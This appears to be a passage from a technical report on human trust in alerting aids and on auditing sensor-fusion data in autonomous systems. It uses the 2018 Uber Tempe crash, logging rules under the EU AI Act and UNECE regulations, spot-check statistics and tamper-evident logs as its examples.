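The top level of the graded alert, "conflict conflict", was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alert in the two-level version, so pilots who heard it had no better reason to act at once. The middle level was about as informative as a coin toss, and it concerned the aircraft that were hardest to judge by eye. Pilots had to learn an extra signal that did little more than prompt them to look at the display.

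About half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflict course, so most alerts were true. Graded alarms can help more when real events are rare, because strong and weak alerts can then differ greatly in how often they are true. In the earlier example of a rare sensor fault, nine out of ten urgent cautions were real, compared with fewer than one in fifty advisories. Wickens and Colcombe warn that their findings may not apply when real events are rare, and call for more research on when graded alarms help.

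The benefit of a three-level alarm also depends on the ordinary alarm it is compared with. According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, earlier research found that people did better with three-level alarms than with an ordinary alarm set to sound at weak evidence, because they responded differently to each level and told true alarms from false ones more accurately. An ordinary alarm with a sensible limit is harder to improve on. Adding more levels may not help. Zirk and colleagues point out that people could treat the two lower levels of a four-level alarm alike, and the two upper levels alike, which would reduce it to an ordinary alarm with a high limit.

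The tasks also differ in how easily people can check an alarm. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the traffic display was on the same screen as the tracking task, so people could check with a glance. In four experiments on a simulated chemical plant that Schuler reviews, people ignored far fewer alarms once they could look up whether an alarm was valid, but went back to ignoring them when the experimenters increased the workload. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, included the effort of checking as one of the conditions they studied. A graded alarm would presumably be most useful where checking is possible but slow, since it helps an operator decide which alarms to check.

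Lowering the threshold for the alert had a much larger effect in the traffic task. Between the two experiments, Wickens and Colcombe changed it so that the alert made four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each. The pilots' sensitivity rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell by about 11 per cent. Each experiment used different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain so large an improvement. But the result suggests that designers should choose a good threshold before they add more alert levels.

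A graded display can also change behaviour without improving decisions. Schuler summarises a study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) in which people searched for possible enemy submarines in a simulated radar task. A graded visual alarm changed where they looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but did not help them distinguish submarines from other objects.

### How well people judge an aid's reliability without a display

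A quality display is more useful if people judge reliability badly on their own. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) distinguishes two abilities. Users are sensitive if their estimates rise and fall with the system's true reliability, and calibrated if their estimates match it. Someone who rates three aids at 60, 70 and 80 per cent when the true figures are 75, 85 and 95 is perfectly sensitive but underestimates each aid by 15 percentage points. The paper examines how both abilities depend on how long people have used the system and how noticeable its errors are.

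A designer needs to know whether users lack calibration or sensitivity. Users who are sensitive but badly calibrated already know when an aid is getting worse and may need only a correct starting figure, while users who are not sensitive need a value that changes with conditions. Both abilities should be easier to learn when errors are noticeable, so they are probably harder to learn with sensor faults such as a frozen vane or a slowly drifting position, which produce few errors that anyone notices.

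Two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler also reviews, followed people as they learned. Participants classified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability was either constant or alternated between 55 and 95 per cent. They noticed the changes and adapted to them. They were slow to increase their use of an aid that started badly and improved, and they changed their use by more when a good aid got worse. In the later study, people began by using the aid too little and were slow to adjust. Someone relying on experience alone would therefore misjudge a newly repaired sensor for a long time.

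With experience, people do come to rely more on more accurate aids, at least in laboratories where they meet enough errors to learn from. Schuler combined the results of many experiments in which people did two tasks at once, and found that the more often an aid's alarms were true, the more often people followed them without checking. The same held when the aid stayed silent. Failures to raise an alarm appeared to affect people's checking somewhat more than false alarms did.

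Knowing an aid's reliability is also useful because an aid that is too unreliable does harm. Wickens and Dixon (2007) analysed 20 studies and found that below about 70 per cent reliability, people on average did worse with the aid than without it. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on such an aid. By contrast, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that most studies find people using automation too little, as Bartlett and McCarley did. A good display of input quality would have to correct both errors, and one that only warned people against relying on the automation would make underuse worse.

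Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Most theories assume that people perceive a system's reliability, develop a level of trust based on it, and act on that trust. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research had failed to confirm the middle step. People may respond to the reliability they perceive regardless of how much they trust the system, so asking pilots whether they trust a new display tells a designer little about how they will use it.

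### One aid or several sensors

The combat, icing and traffic experiments each gave people one aid, which they could compare with what they saw or felt. In the experiment by Sorkin and his colleagues, students had four numbers to combine, but the alarm gave a single likelihood for the whole set. Only Montgomery and Sorkin marked the reliability of each element separately, and their observers had to combine the elements themselves, without software. The evidence for showing a quality value for each input alongside a fused picture is therefore mostly indirect.

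*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) used a simulated military battle in which software identified targets on a shared map and gave probabilities for their identities. One design listed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed them only when users hovered over a dot. Users understood the situation better with the label, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small, and understanding the situation better doesn't guarantee a better decision. Still, it is plausible that displays should show uncertainty without users having to look for it, because users who don't already doubt an identification may not check.

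Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance on an AI system when its performance fluctuates and when it conflicts with other sources. Such conflicts are normal in a ship's combat centre, but experiments with a single aid only partly cover them.

With sensor fusion, unlike with a single aid, an operator may discount an input that the software has already discounted. If the software detects that a radar has become noisier and cuts its weight from 0.2 to 0.06, an operator who sees "radar: poor" may still trust the fused estimate less. The operator's doubt is justified when the software can't allow for the problem, for example when two sources conflict and it can't determine which is wrong. A display should distinguish the two cases, perhaps with "radar noisy, weight reduced"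 for the first and "radar and transponder disagree, cause unknown" for the second. None of these experiments tested whether operators would treat the two messages differently.

### When the displayed quality is wrong

A sensor's quality value can be wrong when its reading is wrong, as when a spoofed receiver reports a small estimated error. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested a mild version of this. According to Schuler, participants ran a simulated warehouse for two or four days with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some were told beforehand that the aid was more or less reliable than it was. These false statements did not affect how far participants followed the aid's alarms or relied on it when it raised no alarm.

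This is only partly reassuring, because the participants heard the false figure once and then spent days using an aid that was wrong a quarter of the time. A ship's officer whose satellite receiver has worked for years has no such run of errors to learn from, and the false figure would stay on the screen.

In Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong advice left pilots worse off than no advice. The 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches, nine of them without any aid. The error was in the advice, not in a confidence value attached to it, but a high confidence value beside wrong advice would presumably make the advice harder to reject. None of the icing, traffic or combat experiments was designed to test a live quality value that stayed high while the input went bad.

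If a display overstates a sensor's reliability, people's tendency to react too little would limit the damage. Suppose a boat is equally likely to be hostile or not, and a sensor that the display rates as 90 per cent reliable reports that it is hostile. An officer who takes the rating at face value is 90 per cent sure that the boat is hostile. One who reacts half as strongly, by taking the square root of the odds of 9 to 1, is 75 per cent sure. The second officer is closer to the truth if the sensor is really right only 60 per cent of the time, but the first is closer if the display is correct. Getting people to rely more on a display therefore increases the harm it does when it is wrong.

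An experiment could directly measure how displays of input quality affect operators' decisions. One group of operators would see quality values that drop when a simulated sensor freezes, another would see values that stay high, and a third would see none. If the second group did much worse than the third, the display would need to be right far more often than wrong to be worth having. Only a comparison of recorded quality values with the true errors can establish how often the display is right in service.

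## How operators can audit an autonomous system's sensor data

Operators need a record of the inputs to the fusion, both to compare a system's quality values with its true errors and to find out after an accident which input was wrong. The fused output is the easiest thing to store, but it isn't enough for either task. Suppose a system has a standard deviation of 0.5 m on file for sensor B and 1 m for sensors A and C, and its log puts an object at 104.1 m. Sensors A, B and C could have read 104.0, 104.1 and 104.2 m, or 100, 106 and 100.5 m. The calculated standard deviation of the estimate is 0.41 m in both cases, because the basic formula doesn't use the readings. An operator who has only the output therefore can't distinguish three healthy sensors from a set in which at least one is badly wrong.

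### What the record must contain

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw readings from every sensor | To compare the sources and repeat the fusion |
| Time of measurement and time of arrival, on one clock | To tell a late reading from a wrong one |
| Calibration dates, settings and software version | The same readings give a different estimate after a wrong setting or an update |
| Weights and residuals | To see how much each input counted and how far it was from the expected value |
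| Rejected readings | The gate may have rejected the good sensor |
| What the operator's screen showed | To judge what the operator could have known |
| What the operator did | To see whether a deselection or override helped or did harm |

Discarding rejected readings to save space can hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose B's reading of 106 m arrives first and becomes the expected value. A's reading of 100 m is then 5.4 standard deviations away and C's is 4.9, so a gate set at three standard deviations rejects both. If the recorder saved only accepted readings, the log would contain only B's reading and would look perfectly consistent.

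Operators can use maintenance entries to date the start of a fault. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, for example, a change in the residuals on the day an engineer replaced the vane would have suggested that the repair caused the fault.

Weights are sometimes too numerous to store, as with a network that weights each part of a camera image separately. Keeping the raw readings and the exact software may take less storage, and an auditor can use them to recalculate the weights for the few seconds that matter.

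### The audit step by step

An auditor should check the timestamps first. Gaps show a dropout, and a value that repeats exactly under new timestamps suggests a frozen sensor, because most working sensors show some noise. Clock errors are harder to spot. If a sensor's timestamps are 0.1 seconds late, an object approaching at 20 m per second appears 2 m too far away, and one moving away at the same speed appears 2 m too near. A fixed bias has the same sign whichever way the object moves, so plotting the residuals against velocity helps to separate the two faults.

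The operator then compares the sources with each other. A and C differ by 0.5 m, which is well within their noise. B is 6 m from A and 5.5 m from C, about five times the gap expected from the stated errors.

Comparing each sensor with the fused estimate instead can mislead. The residuals are −4.1 m for A, +1.9 m for B and −3.6 m for C. B's is the smallest because its reading pulled the estimate towards it. A still looks worst after each residual is divided by the sensor's stated error, at 4.1 against 3.8 for B and 3.6 for C.

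The auditor then looks for a reference, such as a surveyed landmark or a recording from another vessel. It must be independent of the fusion and of whatever might have misled the sensors. Such a reference may settle the matter, but often there isn't one for the moment in question.

Replay means feeding the recorded readings back through the same software. The first run should change nothing and should give 104.1 m again. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the software or settings differ, and later runs can't be trusted until someone finds out why. After that, the auditor repeats the replay without each sensor in turn:

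| Replay | Fused estimate | Change | Gap between the remaining sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sensors | 104.1 m | – | – |
| Without A | 104.9 m | +0.8 m | 5.5 m |
| Without B | 100.25 m | −3.8 m | 0.5 m |
| Without C | 104.8 m | +0.7 m | 6.0 m |

B has the most influence on the estimate, and removing it resolves the conflict, but this doesn't prove that B is faulty. If A and C share a misaligned bracket, both could read almost 6 m short while B is right, and the table would be the same. Leaving out A and C together gives 106 m, so the auditor has two candidate answers.

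When sensors A and C agree but B differs, either B is wrong or A and C both are. Knowing how the sensors fail can help an auditor choose between these explanations. Suppose that each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that a tenth of A's and C's failures have a shared cause, and that B fails independently. A fault in B alone is then about nine times as likely as a simultaneous fault in A and C. If half of A's and C's failures have a shared cause, it is only about twice as likely. An auditor who doesn't know which sensors can fail together can't judge how strong the evidence against B is.

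Replays can also test a particular explanation. Suppose B's data sheet gives a standard deviation of 2 m, but the settings file has 0.5 m. Replaying with the correct figure yields 100.9 m, so most of the error came from the setting, and operators may only need to check B's 6 m disagreement.

Removing a sensor from the replay takes more care when the filter carries its estimate forward, because the sensor's old readings still affect the prediction. Suppose the object is stationary, the filter adds no uncertainty between readings, and the same three readings arrive twice. Leaving B out of only the second round gives 103.1 m, which makes B look fairly harmless, but leaving it out of both rounds gives 100.25 m. The replay therefore has to start before the suspected fault and reapply the gate, since readings that failed against the old prediction may pass against the new one.

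### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the system with one employee at the wheel to supervise it. The vehicle had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the system's data and a playback that Uber supplied:

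| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
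| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The system therefore tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

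The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The permitted braking was too weak to prevent the collision at either the start or the end of that second, so when the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

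Uber's system reported no sensor failure during the trip, so an audit that looked only for a broken sensor might have missed the fault. The sensors had correctly detected something in the road, but the software mishandled their readings. Investigators could see this because the system had logged its intermediate steps with timestamps. The final output alone would have shown a vehicle following its planned route until just before the crash.

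The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed at its first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar produced a new object with no history and no speed. Replaying the data with only the radar and cameras could also have shown whether the system would have kept the earlier estimate.

### What the safety operator could have seen

A tablet in the SUV showed the route and the vehicle's movement. In the last 19 minutes it showed nothing that required a response, and the system gave no alert when it began to hold back braking. The operator apparently had no way to follow the changing classifications, so she could check the software only by watching the road.

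The operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from the moment the radar detected her, but the SUV was still finishing a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes. It reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site. Full braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

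In the video from the forward-facing cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which would have left almost no time to react. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour a few days later found that people could see considerably more than the video suggested. A police officer driving the SUV towards a colleague in similar dark clothing could see her from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have needed to be closer, but the visit still showed that a camera can capture less than a person would have seen.

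The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The camera couldn't see the phone, so investigators also relied on the streaming company's records, which showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

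Uber later ran the crash data through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly about 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about, and the new version contained many changes, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. Replaying the data through the old software with only the tracking history restored would have been more informative.

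Replay also becomes less reliable when the new software acts differently from the software that drove the recorded car. The recordings come from a car that didn't brake, so once the simulated car slows down, someone has to model what its sensors would have detected from its new position.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping them. The blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* puts the minimum period for keeping logs at six months. The duty covers logs that the provider or the organisation using the system controls,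 so an operator whose supplier holds all the data may have little to keep.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Mondaq, postponed them without changing Article 12's requirements. For stand-alone systems in listed fields such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into certain regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

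The Act leaves out most of the vehicles and weapons that depend on sensor fusion. It excludes systems used solely for military purposes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the August 2028 date covers products in section A of the Act's Annex I. Cars, civil aircraft and marine equipment come under section B. Articles 12 and 14 don't directly bind section B products, although regulators must take them into account when they write new rules for those industries. Even where Article 12 applies, it only requires systems to log events, so a list of alerts, faults and overrides might satisfy it without any raw sensor readings.

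Rules for automated road vehicles are more specific about data. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires a device that records events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. In June 2025 the UN's forum for vehicle rules endorsed wider guidance, UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these rules, the device should record time-stamped events continuously, and also record vehicle movements and sensor information around triggers such as a collision.

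A year later the forum voted for a regulation that requires every automated vehicle to have a data storage system and manufacturers to monitor performance after sale (UN News, 2026). The draft, No. 185, isn't binding yet. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months (United Nations, 2026), so the outcome should be known in early 2027.

The length of recording around a trigger determines which faults an auditor can find. An April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records further changes to the data requirements before the June vote. In the Tempe crash, a seven-second window would have started 1.4 seconds before the first detection, but it would not have shown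 that the operator had been looking down for a third of the time the car was moving. It would also miss the start of a slow drift like the Royal Majesty's, and a fault that never causes a collision may leave no sensor data.

Ordinary crash recorders are even less useful for an audit. EU rules for event data recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's location and the date and time of the event from the recorded data. This protects drivers' privacy, but an auditor needs another source for these details to match the recording with a traffic camera or another vehicle's log.

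### Spot checks during operation

Uber's managers could check whether operators were using their phones by reviewing video from the inward-facing cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. But the company admitted that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, and it couldn't document how often it made them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash.

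The operator in the Uber crash had completed the test route 73 times. Suppose an operator watches a phone on one run in five and managers review a random 5 per cent of runs. Each run then has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the phone use, and the chance of discovering it over 73 runs is 52 per cent. Reviewing 20 per cent of runs raises that chance to 95 per cent. After the crash, Uber returned to using two operators per vehicle and installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

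The same method can test the sensors. Every half hour, software could pick a track at random, and a ship's officer could open the raw radar picture and transponder report behind it and record whether they support the fused position. The random choice matters because officers choosing for themselves would check only the tracks that already look odd.

If 2 per cent of tracks are wrong and the crew make 20 checks in a watch, the chance of picking at least one wrong track is 33 per cent. Over ten watches it is 98 per cent. After 100 random checks without an error, the crew can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, and bringing that limit down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks. These figures hold only if an officer who opens the raw data notices the mismatch, which the experiments on checking behaviour give reason to doubt. Spot checks are good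 at finding common faults and measuring how often they occur, but they offer little protection against a sudden failure between two checks.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes fitting such checks to the operator's workload on a submarine, where one sailor monitors cyber alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices alongside other duties. The software would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already collects, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts. It would then handle each alert itself, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask for a full audit, or refer the case to specialists ashore if the submarine can communicate.

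Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever the software does. They therefore require the software to save every item it handles on its own for later audit, and to periodically send the sailor a sample for compulsory review. Both ideas would suit sensor data, but the design is untested and its workload rules are educated guesses. Reducing checks whenever the crew are busy would also mean the fewest checks during an attack. Conklin and colleagues partly guard against this by lowering the threshold for alerting the sailor when the network is more exposed to intrusion. A fusion system would need a similar rule for areas with known jamming.

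### Storage

Eleven cameras that each take ten two-megapixel pictures a second, at three bytes per pixel, produce about 2.4 terabytes an hour before compression. Recording 1,000 residuals, weights and other values ten times a second takes about 0.3 gigabytes an hour. Compression makes the pictures manageable, but it can also remove the fine detail that would reveal a failing sensor.

A practical compromise is to keep the small values for months, hold the raw data in a buffer that continually overwrites itself, and save the buffer when a trigger event occurs. The choice of trigger is disputed. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, a May 2026 paper by the vehicle makers' association OICA and the parts makers' association CLEPA, argues that sudden braking triggers recording too often for trucks and buses to store the data over several months. It favours using detected collisions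 as the trigger, supplemented by a signal from the airbag system or a new trigger. The associations' members would have to pay for the extra storage, but the storage problem is real. A collision trigger, however, would not capture near misses, from which an operator could learn before anyone gets hurt.

For sensor faults, a better trigger for saving data would be a large residual, a rejected reading or an operator deselecting a sensor. None of these would catch two frozen vanes that agree with each other, so the system should also save some stretches of data at random.

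### Access and tampering

In Tempe, the NTSB depended on Uber for the data summary, the playback and much of the explanation of how the software worked. Its three-member group on the vehicle's automation included Uber's chief of staff for the test programme and an adviser from Volvo. Investigators need such people, because outsiders can rarely interpret a manufacturer's private data format. But a navy or shipping company without the support of an accident agency may get no such help. Buyers can reduce this problem if the purchase contract requires the manufacturer to supply readable copies of the raw data and the software to replay them.

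TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists tamper protection, data retention and access for authorised parties among the standards that storage systems for automated vehicles will have to meet. A common way to protect a log against tampering is to give each entry a short code, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an entry then has to recalculate every later code to hide the change. A manufacturer that holds the whole log could do that, so an outside body needs to keep copies of the codes as the system produces them.

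Operators can also check a system's records against those of a second recorder. Volvo's own modules in the Tempe vehicle had stored some of the same movements as Uber's system, and the NTSB checked that the two agreed. It could not check the classifications this way because only Uber's system recorded them. Nothing suggests that Uber altered them, and they reflected badly on the company.

Codes and a second recorder cannot correct a false reading. If a spoofer makes a satellite receiver report a false position, a tamper-proof log will preserve that position.

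### Missing ground truth

In most audits, no one can be certain what the sensors detected, whereas after the Tempe crash everyone knew what the object in the road had been. A ship may record a doubtful track that passes ten miles away and disappears, and replaying the data will not establish what it was. If the auditor counts only the tracks that someone later identified, the result may be too favourable, because easy tracks are more likely to be identified.

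Operators can establish some ground truth in advance. A ship passes charted lighthouses whose positions are accurate to a few metres, and a navy can have its own aircraft fly past at agreed times with independent position recorders. Comparing the fused tracks with these known positions measures the system's errors. The results apply best to similar conditions, so a test on a clear day with every sensor working is weak evidence of how the system performs on a night with jamming. To test that case, the crew would have to switch off or degrade some of the inputs and record what the operators saw and did as well as the sensor data.
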